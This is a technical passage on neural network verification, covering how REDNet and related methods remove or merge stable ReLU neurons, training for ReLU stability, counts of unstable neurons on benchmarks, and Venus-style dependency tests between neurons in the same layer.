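The method works with full weight matrices, so REDNet first converts convolutional layers into fully connected ones. A convolution that slides a 3 × 3 filter over a 28 × 28 image uses the same nine weights at every position. The equivalent 784 × 784 matrix has 614,656 entries, of which at most 7,056 are non-zero, and software can compute the convolution much faster than the full matrix product. Merging then destroys most of the remaining structure, since a merged neuron depends on every input that any of its k predecessors depended on. The new identity matrices, however, are almost entirely zeros. When Zhong and colleagues ran the incomplete verifier PRIMA on reduced networks, they had it store such layers in a sparse format.

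The conversion can also help with verifiers that support few kinds of layer. REDNet turns residual networks, in which some values skip layers, into plain sequences of layers. It passes the skipping values through each ReLU layer using neurons that a bias shift keeps active. PRIMA crashed on one residual network for classifying handwritten digits but could process its reduced form. REDNet cannot convert a layer that multiplies the outputs of two other layers, because that operation is not linear.

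Reducing the network can also change the search unpredictably, because α,β-CROWN and the verifier VeriNet choose splits using heuristics that depend on the network's structure. On the reduced network, they may choose different splits and produce different subproblems, which may help or hinder verification.

Rounding is a more serious concern for a proof. The equivalence holds for real numbers, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation introduces floating-point error, and they suggest using higher precision to limit it. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, a similar merger that is mathematically exact changes a network's scores by about 0.00003 in single precision. Large bias shifts increase the error. Single-precision numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 1,000 to a small value and subtracting it again loses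 any finer detail. Too small a shift is also risky. The merged neuron m1 has a lower bound of exactly 0, and if rounding makes this bound slightly negative, the verifier will treat m1 as unstable and may split on it.

If a verifier finds a counterexample on the reduced network, it can check the counterexample by running the original network on that input. A proof can't be checked as quickly, so the verifier should use the original network for any property that holds only by a margin close to the rounding error.

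### Why verifiers seldom rebuild at each search node

Zhong and colleagues reduce the network once, before the search, and use the smaller network for all the subproblems. A verifier could in principle build an even smaller network for each subproblem, because every split fixes more phases.

Because of the sign condition described above, a neuron that the verifier split on still restricts the inputs, so its pre-activation has to remain in the problem even after its ReLU is removed. Only neurons whose phases follow from the split can be removed completely. Rebuilding the network also takes time, and the verifier may need the result for only one bound computation. It also makes it harder to process many subproblems in one batch, because the rebuilt networks would have different shapes, whereas copies of one network with different bounds can share the same matrix operations.

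Simplex solvers have a similar reason to leave the equations unchanged. Marabou's splits change only bounds because adding an equation would force it to recompute its whole tableau, the table of equations that simplex operates on. VeriStable also fixes phases within a branch without modifying the network, which Duong and colleagues present as a difference from earlier work on stable neurons.

Building many reduced networks can make sense if each will be used many times. Lahav and Katz did this to speed up evaluation of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each box. At run time, the system would find the box that contains the input and evaluate only that copy. The boxes are ordinary input regions, so no sign conditions have to be kept for the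 fixed neurons. Over the full input domain, Lahav and Katz could remove only 4.2 per cent of the neurons as stable. Within a box, MILP bounds alone fixed 67.3 per cent on average. They ran their full procedure on 50 of the boxes, and in some it removed every ReLU, leaving a single linear function.

### Exact compression

The same deletions can permanently shrink a network for use on devices with little memory. Neurons must then be stable over the whole domain of valid inputs, so stable neurons are much rarer than in a robustness query.

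Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, removed only inactive neurons. They ran each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks on 20,000 random inputs and kept as candidates the neurons that were zero on every one of these inputs, 1,069 out of 13,500. They then used Marabou to check each candidate separately, leaving out all later layers because these cannot affect it. Marabou proved that 535 were always inactive and that 15 were not, and it timed out after four hours on the other 519. The 535 removable neurons make up 4 per cent of all neurons, and the network that shrank most lost 29 of its 300. The true share could be nearly twice as high, because the undecided candidates may also be removable.

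The guarantee is slightly weaker than exact equivalence. Marabou could not express that an output differs from 0, so Gokulanathan and colleagues checked whether it could reach 0.01. A neuron with a maximum output of 0.005 would therefore be treated as always 0. They found almost the same neurons with other thresholds, which suggests that such cases are rare. Lahav and Katz later extended the method to neurons that are always active, which raised the share of removable neurons on the full domain only from 4 to 4.2 per cent.

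LEO, the algorithm in Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, also merges active neurons, but by a different rule from REDNet's. It looks for active neurons in a layer whose weights are a linear combination of the weights of other active neurons there. In the REDNet example, x4 and x6 have the same weights and x6 = x4 − 1, so LEO could delete x6 and adjust the output layer to

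y1 = x10 − x12 − 1
y2 = 2x9 + x10 + x12 − 1.

This also leaves two active neurons, and it needs no bias shift because both come from the original network. If a whole layer is stable, LEO removes it and directly connects the layers on either side.

The rule merged no neurons in experiments by Serra and colleagues, who trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers and used MILPs to find the stable neurons. In networks with 100 neurons per layer and strong ℓ1 regularisation, a training penalty on the size of the weights, an average of 57.7 neurons in the second layer were stably active. All of the compression came from removing inactive neurons, and 138 of the 200 hidden neurons remained. REDNet's rule does not need linearly dependent weights. With ten outputs, it would reduce the second layer to about 27 neurons and the first to about 55, or 82 in total.

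The number of neurons that could be removed depended more on training than on the choice of algorithm. Without regularisation, LEO removed no neurons. A mild penalty made about 30 of the 200 removable and improved accuracy from 98.00 to 98.14 per cent. A strong penalty doubled the number of removable neurons but lowered accuracy to 97.14 per cent.

LEO solves separate MILPs for each neuron, which limits it to small networks. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced these with a single MILP that searches for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into phases not yet observed. Each input it finds rules out more candidates. When no input can put any remaining candidate into a new phase, all the remaining candidates are stable. On classifiers of small colour images, this was 183 times faster than the old method at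 the median. They also found that, of the neurons that kept one phase on all the training images, about 1 per cent changed phase on the test images. Skipping the proof may therefore be acceptable for compression, but a verifier that treated these neurons as stable could certify a false property.

Recent work has mostly moved towards such approximations. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) uses the substitution for active neurons to compress networks, folding neurons that behave linearly into the next layer. Plate and colleagues change the biases of neurons that are almost always in one phase so that they become stable, and merge neurons that tend to switch together. On an optimisation problem from chemical engineering with three embedded networks, this cut solving time by 40 to 50 per cent and gave solutions within 1 per cent of the reference. Their bias changes alter the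 function the network computes, unlike REDNet's, which cancel out. To use such a network in a proof about the original, a verifier would also need a bound on the difference between the two. These bounds can be very loose. When Lahav and Katz replaced ReLUs with linear functions that were each off by at most 0.01, they could guarantee only that the output error was at most 525.

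## How many neurons bounds alone can fix

The share of neurons whose phases bounds can fix varies greatly between networks. Zhong and colleagues measured it indirectly on 12 image classifiers, with about 30 robustness properties for each, by running CROWN, applying REDNet and counting the ReLU neurons that remained. The classifiers label images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The last column shows how many times faster α,β-CROWN ran on the reduced network.

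| Network | ReLU layers | Listed defence | Neurons | Left | Share left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 256×6, fully connected | 6 | none | 1,536 | 992 | 64.6% | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 Resnet4b | 10 | none | 14,436 | 7,607 | 52.7% | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 ResnetA | 8 | none | 11,364 | 4,655 | 41.0% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 ResnetB | 8 | none | 11,364 | 4,426 | 38.9% | 1.37 |
| MNIST ConvMed | 3 | none | 5,704 | 2,211 | 38.8% | 1.20 |
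| CIFAR-10 8_255Simp | 3 | none | 16,634 | 2,168 | 13.0% | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 6 | PGD | 62,464 | 6,495 | 10.4% | 1.35 |
| MNIST SkipNet | 6 | DiffAI | 71,650 | 7,019 | 9.8% | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 WideKW | 3 | none | 6,244 | 567 | 9.1% | 1.14 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 6 | DiffAI | 48,064 | 3,251 | 6.8% | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 Med | 10 | mixed | 55,460 | 2,395 | 4.3% | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100 Large | 10 | mixed | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.5% | 2.52 |

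The defences are training methods that make a network more robust. PGD training uses images altered by an attack, DiffAI uses bounds propagated through the network, and mixed training combines the two.

The networks shrank by a factor of 10.6 on average, and by a factor of 95 for one property, but the two CIFAR-100 networks account for half of the average reduction factor. The average percentage of neurons left was 24 per cent, and more than a third remained in five of the 12 networks.

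### Why these counts overstate the unstable neurons

The table also counts REDNet's merged neurons, which are active. In the earlier 3,000-neuron example, only 300 of the 630 remaining neurons were unstable.

The effect grows with depth. In the six-layer 256×6 network, each unstable neuron can account for up to six neurons after reduction, and the ten outputs can account for up to 60. With U unstable neurons, the reduced network therefore has at most 60 + 6U neurons. It has 992, so U is at least 155, and the share of unstable neurons could be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent.

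The range is narrower for WideKW, which has only three ReLU layers. Its reduced size is at most 30 + 3U, so between 179 and 567 (3 to 9 per cent) of its 6,244 neurons are unstable.

### What tighter bounds add

CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule. A slower variant, α-CROWN, optimises the slopes to tighten the bounds. On the 256×6 network, it lowered the reduced size from 992 to 901 but took 3.1 seconds instead of 0.14.

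The other networks gained less. On the ten where a comparison was possible, α-CROWN removed a further 0.6 to 3.2 per cent of the remaining neurons and took 6 to 18 times as long. It ran out of memory on the largest network. Zhong and colleagues used plain CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

The gap between interval arithmetic and linear programming is larger, but only in the deeper layers. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on a small convolutional MNIST network whose input pixels could each vary by 0.1. The reference counts came from the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which tightened its bounds by linear programming.

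| Layer | Neurons | Unstable, linear programming | Unstable, interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 1,568 | 185 | 188 |
| 3 | 100 | 32 | 70 |

Interval arithmetic more than doubled the count in the third layer, but the total rose by only 15 per cent because that layer is small. A refined version substitutes the formulas of active neurons into the next layer so that terms can cancel, which reduced the third-layer count from 70 to 43.

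Depth also matters when the bounds are good. With linear programming, 2 per cent of neurons were unstable in the first layer, 12 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third. But depth alone cannot explain Zhong and colleagues' results, since α-CROWN helped the eight- and ten-layer residual networks much less than the six-layer fully connected one.

### How much time the reduction saves

α,β-CROWN ran 1.12 times faster on the 256×6 network, which shrank 1.55 times, and 2.52 times faster on CIFAR-100 Large, which shrank 40 times. The average speed-up was 1.52. With a limit of 300 seconds per property, the number of timeouts fell from 24 to 13 out of 359.

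Between those extremes, gains are only loosely related to how much a network shrank. WideKW shrank by a factor of 11 but gained only a factor of 1.14, while ResnetB shrank by a factor of 2.6 and gained 1.37. REDNet reduces the arithmetic α,β-CROWN does but not the number of splits, and converting convolutions uses up some of that saving. The five networks with more than 40,000 neurons gained a factor of 1.94 on average, compared with 1.23 for the other seven.

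Two other verifiers also benefited, though their headline figures need some unpacking:

- VeriNet proved 102 properties instead of 81. Of the 21 extra proofs, 18 are for two networks that it could not load in their original form. On the six networks that it supported in both forms, it proved three more properties and ran 1.65 times faster on average.
- PRIMA proved 98 properties instead of 61. The two CIFAR-100 networks supplied 21 of the extra proofs, because PRIMA had timed out on every one of their properties before the reduction. Its average speed-up of 1.99 owes most to two networks where it ran about five times faster. On the other seven with comparable times, the factor was between 0.8 and 1.3.

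PRIMA's average time rose on one network, CIFAR-10 ConvBig, from 228 to 282 seconds. PRIMA rules out the wrong labels one at a time and stops as soon as it fails on one. On the reduced network, it ruled out labels that had previously stopped it, so it ran for longer. It also proved 14 properties instead of 5, so the longer time is weak evidence that reduction does harm.

### Training for stability

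All five networks with a listed defence kept at most 10.4 per cent of their neurons, while the undefended ones kept between 9.1 and 64.6 per cent. Either training or size could explain the difference, because the defended networks are also the five largest. Xiao and colleagues provide a better test of training because they changed it without changing the architecture.

They began with adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, and then added one technique at a time. The results below are for their MNIST network of 4,804 neurons, at a perturbation of 0.1. "Proved robust" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved robustness within the time limit.

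| Training | Unstable neurons | Average solving time (s) | Test accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 | 99.17% | 19.00% |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 505 | 22.0 | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| + removal of tiny weights | 503 | 11.7 | 98.99% | 89.13% |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 278 | 6.4 | 98.94% | 91.58% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.49 | 98.68% | 94.33% |

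The first row comes from only 100 images with a time limit of one hour each, and the others come from 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. In the fourth step, Xiao and colleagues replaced a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10 per cent of training images activated it, and with the identity if fewer than 10 per cent left it inactive.

The stability penalty was their main contribution. For a neuron with bounds l and u, it adds

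−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the quantity that training minimises. If the bounds have opposite signs, their product is negative and the penalty goes up. In the four-neuron network, n11 has bounds −1 and 2 and a penalty of 0.76, while n22 has bounds 0 and 3 and a penalty of −0.76. A direct count of unstable neurons would not work here, because small changes in the weights usually leave it unchanged and so give training no direction to follow.

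Training needs bounds at every step, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic. As a result, the penalty also falls on stable neurons with loose bounds. Neuron n23 is always active, but its interval bounds of −0.5 and 2.5 give it a penalty of 0.24. With the true bounds of 0.5 and 2.5, the penalty would be −0.98.

Compared with the training method in the fourth row, the penalty made MNIST verification 13 times faster at a perturbation of 0.1, 8 times faster at 0.2 and 4 times faster at 0.3. Test accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16 per cent of the number without a penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by a full percentage point.

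The results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. At a perturbation of 2/255, verification was 1.6 times faster, but accuracy fell from 64.6 to 61.1 per cent. At 8/255, verification was 3.7 times faster, but accuracy fell from 50.7 to 40.5 per cent. The share of images proved robust at 8/255 rose from 7.1 to 20.3 per cent, yet the share that withstood a strong attack fell from 31.3 to 26.8 per cent.

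As Duong and colleagues point out, such training does not help verify an existing network. It produces a different one, which may be acceptable to a developer who can still retrain but not to someone checking a finished product.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) refines the idea by penalising the distance to stability, min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0)), which is how far the nearer bound has to move to reach zero. This distance is 1 for n11 and 0 for n22. The tanh penalty is almost flat for very wide bounds, such as −10 and 10, so it does little to move either bound during training, whereas the distance falls steadily as one of them approaches zero.

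### The effect of the perturbation radius

A neuron that is stable over a region is stable over every region inside it. For a fixed network, shrinking the perturbation can therefore only increase the number of stable neurons. Zhong and colleagues also note that smaller perturbations allow more reduction. They state the radius only for CIFAR-10 ConvBig (about 0.0078), so differences in radius may explain some of the variation between their networks.

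The number of unstable neurons can fall as the radius grows if a separate network is adversarially trained for each radius. Without the stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks had 278 unstable neurons at a perturbation of 0.1, 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3. The stronger adversarial training at larger radii evidently more than made up for the larger region.

### Counts on recent benchmarks

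Current verifiers still have to handle hundreds or thousands of unstable neurons on standard benchmarks. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, in which 800 to 1,600 of the 6,244 neurons (13 to 26 per cent) are unstable. WideKW also has 6,244 neurons, but at most 567 are unstable, so size alone is a poor predictor of the number of unstable neurons.

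*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) gives figures for seven benchmarks. Its method tests every unstable neuron in both phases before the search begins, so the number of neurons tested serves as a count of unstable neurons. Davis and Wu ran the method in Marabou on the first three benchmarks and in α,β-CROWN on the other four.

| Benchmark | Average unstable neurons tested | Timeouts |
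|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (language processing) | 105 | 235 of 1,076 |
| ACAS Xu | 182 | 15 of 163 |
| MNIST | 353 | 85 of 251 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 863 | 8 of 200 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 1,239 | 16 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 1,700 | 22 of 200 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 2,286 | 33 of 200 |

These averages are probably somewhat high, because the method sometimes repeats its tests during the search, which can count a neuron twice, and because the averages leave out problems on which it tested no neurons. If repeats are rare, about 60 per cent of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network are unstable at the start. Small networks can therefore have a larger share of unstable neurons than big image classifiers, whose input regions are usually tiny.

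### Updating bounds during the search

After a split, bounds can fix more neurons only if the verifier recomputes the bounds. For the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues put the time for a full recomputation at about 10 seconds per subproblem. This is far too slow for thousands of subproblems, so verifiers such as α,β-CROWN have usually kept the hidden-layer bounds computed at the start of the search.

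Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, updates these bounds with less computation. It turns each split into a linear constraint on the inputs and can use that constraint in two ways. Suppose the verifier assumes that n11 is inactive in the four-neuron network, so x1 ≤ x2. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box. Since x1 is at least 0, x2 must be too, and its range narrows from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Evaluating n12 = −x1 + x2 over the smaller box gives [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 1], which still does not fix its phase. *Complete clipping* minimises −x1 + x2 subject to x1 ≤ x2. The minimum is 0, so n12 is active.

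Relaxed clipping is much cheaper because all neurons share the new box. In the 10-second example, re-evaluating the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds. Complete clipping has to solve a small optimisation problem for every bound, and Zhou and colleagues tested how many neurons deserve that effort on CIFAR CNN-A-Mix:

| Neurons per layer with complete clipping | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time (s) |
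|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| all unstable neurons | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Tightening every unstable neuron cut the number of subproblems by 69 per cent but nearly doubled the time. Tightening a few well-chosen neurons and leaving the rest unstable worked better for a verifier with a time limit.

### Why the count does not predict difficulty

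Fixing ten more phases divides the worst-case number of configurations by 1,024, but actual searches explore far fewer configurations than the worst case. The 256×6 network has at least 155 unstable neurons on average, yet α,β-CROWN proved 29 of its 30 properties in about 100 seconds each.

Among the four benchmarks for α,β-CROWN in Davis and Wu's results, those with more unstable neurons had more timeouts, although their time limits differed. The three benchmarks for Marabou all had a 20-minute limit and show no such pattern. SafeNLP has the fewest unstable neurons, but 22 per cent of its problems timed out, compared with 9 per cent for ACAS Xu.

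Solving time and the number of unstable neurons diverge even more clearly in Xiao and colleagues' measurements. Removing tiny weights halved the solving time, because sparser weights make the linear programs smaller, but it barely changed the count. As the perturbation grew from 0.1 to 0.3, the count fell from 278 to 161 but the average time rose from 6.4 to 11.8 seconds. With the stability penalty, a CIFAR-10 network with 54 unstable neurons took 22 seconds, while an MNIST network with 101 took half a second. Xiao and colleagues found that time and count correlate strongly overall, but some problems with few 0/1 variables were still slow, and they left the reason as an open question.

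Part of the reason is the property being verified. The four-neuron network has three undecided neurons whatever the property, but the big-M upper bound of 4/3 on y2 − y1 proves y2 − y1 < 1.4 without a split, while proving y2 − y1 < 1.2 needed one.

Unstable neurons also differ in how much they loosen the relaxation. The triangle that replaces a ReLU is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −l·u/(u − l). This height is 2/3 for n11 but only about 0.01 for a neuron with bounds −0.01 and 3. Leaving the second neuron unstable barely loosens the output bound unless later layers magnify the error. Zhou and colleagues choose neurons for complete clipping by multiplying this height by an estimate of the neuron's effect on the output bound.

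*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) builds a verification method on the same observation. The method gives 0/1 variables to a limited number of important unstable neurons and relaxes the others, so its worst-case running time grows exponentially only with the number selected. However, it may fail to prove a true property if it selects the wrong neurons. For example, it would fail to prove y2 − y1 < 1.2 if it selected n21 instead of n11.

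Finally, a count ignores dependencies between the phases. Only two of the eight configurations in the four-neuron network matter, but even the tightest bounds on individual neurons cannot show this.

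## Dependencies between two neurons in the same layer

A *dependency* between two neurons means that a particular phase of one implies a particular phase of the other. Botoeva and colleagues introduced the term with Venus. When a verifier assumes one neuron's phase in a split, a dependency lets it fix the other's phase too.

Ordinary bound propagation does not find dependencies between two neurons in the same layer, because neither is an input to the other. After a split on n11, interval arithmetic updates the second layer but leaves the bounds on n12 unchanged, because n12 depends only on x1 and x2, whose ranges are the same as before.

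### Four kinds of dependency

Either phase of a neuron p can force either phase of a neuron q, which gives four kinds.

| Dependency | Contrapositive | Excluded phases |
|---|---|---|
| p active → q active | q inactive → p inactive | p active, q inactive |
| p active → q inactive | q active → p inactive | both active |
| p inactive → q active | q inactive → p active | both inactive |
| p inactive → q inactive | q active → p active | p inactive, q active |

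A dependency and its contrapositive exclude the same pair of phases, so a verifier that proves one can use both. Davis and Wu define an implication by the pair it excludes and write it as a clause with two literals, such as "p is inactive or q is active". They count a pair as excluded if no counterexample has those phases. Some of their implications may therefore fail for inputs in the region that are not counterexamples, as may phases fixed using the property.

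With n unstable neurons, 2ⁿ⁻² configurations contain the excluded pair of phases, because the other n − 2 neurons can be in any phase. One dependency therefore removes a quarter of the 2ⁿ configurations. In the four-neuron network, "n11 active → n12 inactive" removes two of the eight configurations, and "n11 inactive → n12 active" removes another two.

### How dependencies combine

If k dependencies involve 2k different neurons, they leave (3/4)ᵏ of the configurations. Reducing the number of configurations by a factor of about 1,000 takes 24 such dependencies or ten fixed phases.

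Dependencies that share neurons can rule out a much larger or smaller share of configurations than the same number of dependencies on separate neurons. Nine dependencies on 18 different neurons leave 7.5 per cent of the configurations. If one neuron's active phase instead forces nine others to be active, those nine can take all 512 combinations of phases when the first is inactive, but only one when it is active. This leaves 513 of 1,024 configurations, or about half.

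If the same ten neurons form a chain, where each one's active phase forces the next to be active, only 11 configurations remain, because every neuron after the first active one must also be active. Ten neurons whose pre-activations are x1 minus ten decreasing thresholds form such a chain. The chain also implies many further dependencies, such as one from the first neuron to the third, but these exclude no additional configurations. The number of dependencies a verifier finds is therefore a poor measure of how much they reduce the search.

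### The missing quadrant

Let a and b be the pre-activations of two neurons in the first layer. Both are affine functions of the inputs, so as the inputs vary over a box, the point (a, b) covers a convex polygon. The two axes divide the plane into four quadrants, one for each pair of phases. A dependency holds when the polygon does not intersect one of these quadrants.

For example, let x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and let

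a = x1 + x2 − 1.5,  b = x1 − 0.2.

The corners of the input square map to the (a, b) values (0.5, 0.8), (−1.5, 0.8), (−3.5, −1.2) and (−1.5, −1.2). Both neurons are unstable. The polygon with these corners overlaps three quadrants but not the one where a is positive and b is negative, so b is active whenever a is active.

The same fact is visible in the input square, where the pre-activation a is zero on the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 and b is zero on the line x1 = 0.2. These lines cross at (0.2, 1.3), just outside the square. Two first-layer neurons whose pre-activations each take both signs always have a dependency if no input in the region makes both pre-activations zero. The polygon then does not contain the origin, so there are numbers α and β for which αa + βb is negative throughout the polygon. Neither number can be zero, since one of the pre-activations would then never change sign. Because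 the sum is negative, the polygon has no points in the quadrant where αa and βb are both at least 0. In the example, a − b is at most −0.3, so α = 1 and β = −1.

### The test in Venus

Lemma 1 of Botoeva and colleagues identifies the empty quadrant by bounding each pre-activation over the inputs where the other is zero.

| Dependency | a wherever b = 0 | b wherever a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a active → b inactive | negative | negative |
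| a inactive → b active | positive | positive |
| a active → b active | negative | positive |
| a inactive → b inactive | positive | negative |

In the example, b = 0 means x1 = 0.2, so a = x2 − 1.3, which is at most −0.3. If a = 0, then x1 = 1.5 − x2, which is at least 0.5, so b is at least 0.3. This matches the third row.

To prove that row, suppose its two conditions hold but some input u gives a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. The conditions imply that neither a nor b is zero at u, so a is positive and b is negative there. Since b is unstable, there is also an input v where b is positive. The input region is convex, so it contains the segment from u to v.

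1. Along the segment, b goes from negative to positive, so it is zero at some point m. By the first condition, a is negative there.
2. Since a is positive at u and negative at m, it is zero at some point between them.
3. At that point b has not yet reached zero, so it is negative. This contradicts the second condition, which requires b to be positive wherever a is zero.

The other rows follow by reversing the sign of a, b or both. Conversely, if every input with a ≥ 0 has b > 0, both conditions in the third row hold. Botoeva and colleagues therefore state the lemma as "if and only if".

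### Pairs that reach zero together

The strict inequalities make the test miss the simplest pair in the four-neuron network, n11 and n12. Since n12 = −n11, the two neurons have opposite signs everywhere except on the line x1 = x2, where both are zero. Zero is neither negative nor positive, so no row of the lemma applies.

Replacing "negative" with "at most 0" and "positive" with "at least 0" would be unsound. For example, two neurons with pre-activations z and 2z, where z ranges from −1 to 1, are both zero at z = 0, so they would pass all four weakened tests. The first row would then rule out both neurons being active, but both are active at z = 1. Together, the four rows would exclude every pair of phases, so the verifier could "prove" any property.

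The strict test can also miss pairs that are not multiples of each other. If we change 1.5 to 1.2 in the earlier example, a ≥ 0 still forces x1 to be at least 0.2, so b is at least 0. But both pre-activations are zero at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 1, so we cannot deduce this dependency from the lemma.

A more direct test gives the right answer for all three pairs. The verifier assumes a ≥ 0 and minimises b under that constraint. If the minimum is at least 0, the verifier can fix b as active whenever a is active. Complete clipping used this calculation above to show that n12 is active when n11 is inactive. The test also finds the dependency in the example with 1.2, where the minimum is exactly 0. For z and 2z, the maximum of 2z subject to z ≥ 0 is 2, so the test does not declare them mutually exclusive.

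Papers differ on which phase a pre-activation of zero belongs to. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) counts it as active only, so every input has exactly one configuration. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both active and inactive. A verifier that counts zero as both may exclude configurations as long as every input keeps at least one.

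In the first layer, this makes it safe to ignore inputs with a pre-activation of exactly zero when looking for dependencies. There is always an input arbitrarily close by where no unstable neuron is at zero, and its configuration is also valid for the original input. In later layers, a pre-activation can be zero over a whole range of inputs. For x in [−1, 1], take two second-layer neurons with pre-activations

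c = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5),  d = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.25.

Whenever c is positive or negative, x is more than 0.5 away from 0, so d is positive. A verifier that ignored the inputs with c = 0 would conclude that both phases of c force d to be active, and hence that d is always active. But d is −0.25 at x = 0. The strict test does not make this mistake, because it requires d to be positive wherever c is zero.

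### Later layers

After the first layer, the lemma's condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. This is because, as with interval bounds, a verifier that treats the previous layer's outputs as independent has to test a box containing combinations of outputs that the network never produces.

Suppose the second layer of the four-neuron network had two more neurons with pre-activations

g = ReLU(n11) − 0.5,  h = ReLU(n12) − 0.5.

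At most one of the two ReLU outputs is above zero for any input, so g and h are never both active. Venus's test, however, lets the outputs vary independently over [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Where h = 0, the output of n12 is 0.5, but these ranges still allow the output of n11 to be 2, which makes g = 1.5. Venus therefore doesn't detect the dependency.

The dependencies that the test finds are valid because every reachable point lies in the box, so any quadrant that is empty for the box is also empty for the network.

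A tighter convex set would not be enough here either. The reachable outputs of n11 and n12 form an L, with one segment along each axis meeting at the origin. The smallest convex set that contains the L is a triangle, which includes the point (0.8, 0.55), where both g and h are active. Proving this dependency requires reasoning through the ReLUs. If g ≥ 0, the output of n11 is at least 0.5, so n11 is active and is itself at least 0.5. Then n12 is at most −0.5, so its output is 0 and h is −0.5. This argument passes through the first layer, so it combines dependencies between layers.

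### Computing the bounds

The lemma requires the extreme values of one pre-activation where the other is zero. Botoeva and colleagues suggest interval arithmetic for this. One way to apply it is to solve the equation for one input and substitute the result, but the outcome then depends on which input the verifier eliminates. For a = 0 in the example with 1.5:

- Eliminating x1 gives b = 1.3 − x2, with the range [0.3, 2.3]. This proves that b is positive.
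- Eliminating x2 leaves b = x1 − 0.2, with the range [−1.2, 0.8]. This proves nothing.

Interval arithmetic gives a loose bound here because it does not enforce the eliminated input's range. The true range of b on this line is [0.3, 0.8].

The exact bound is a linear program over a box with a single extra constraint. Zhou and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the *continuous knapsack problem*, in which one fills a knapsack with divisible goods and takes those with the most value per unit of weight first. To minimise b subject to a ≥ 0, the greedy method runs as follows:

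1. Start at x1 = x2 = −1, where b has its lowest value of −1.2. Here a is −3.5, so it has to rise by 3.5.
2. Increase x2 first, because this raises a without raising b. At x2 = 1, a has reached −1.5.
3. Increase x1, which raises a and b equally. At x1 = 0.5, a is 0 and b is 0.3.

The method sorts the n inputs by the ratio of their two weights, so its running time is proportional to n log n. The same procedure works for the condition a = 0, except that a may start above zero and have to decrease.

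Zhou and colleagues solve the problem in its dual form, which has only one unknown, a multiplier β ≥ 0 for the constraint. In the example, the dual function is

D(β) = 1.5β − 0.2 − |1 − β| − |β|.

Every value of D(β) is a valid lower bound on b, and the largest is the exact minimum. D is concave and piecewise linear, so it reaches its maximum at an end point or a kink. Here the kinks are at β = 0 and β = 1, where D is −1.2 and 0.3, so the minimum of b is again 0.3.

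A graphics processor can solve many such problems in parallel. When there are several constraints, Zhou and colleagues adjust one multiplier at a time, which gives approximate bounds. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and the errors were similar.

Speed matters because the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of unstable neurons. A layer with 512 unstable neurons has 130,816 pairs. Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on 100 robustness queries for a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons. Adding only same-layer dependencies to the big-M encoding reduced the average time from 38.2 to 33.0 seconds on the queries that every configuration could verify. The number of solved queries stayed at 98.

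### Joint relaxations of several neurons

A verifier can also use the shape of the polygon without choosing phases. *Multi-neuron relaxations* do this by adding linear inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once.

Write fa and fb for the ReLU outputs of a and b in the example with 1.5. The usual triangles relax each neuron separately. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 1, where a = −0.3 and b = 0, they allow fa = 0.4 together with fb = 0. But the polygon guarantees two further inequalities:

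- fa ≤ 0.625·fb
- fb − b ≤ 0.8·(fa − a)

If b is inactive, fb = 0, so the first inequality forces fa = 0. If a is active, fa = a, so the second inequality forces fb = b. Together, the two inequalities express the dependency and its contrapositive without any 0/1 variables. They also exclude the false point above before any split. A constraint on the phase variables alone, such as the dependency cuts that Venus adds to its MILP, would still allow that point in the relaxation.

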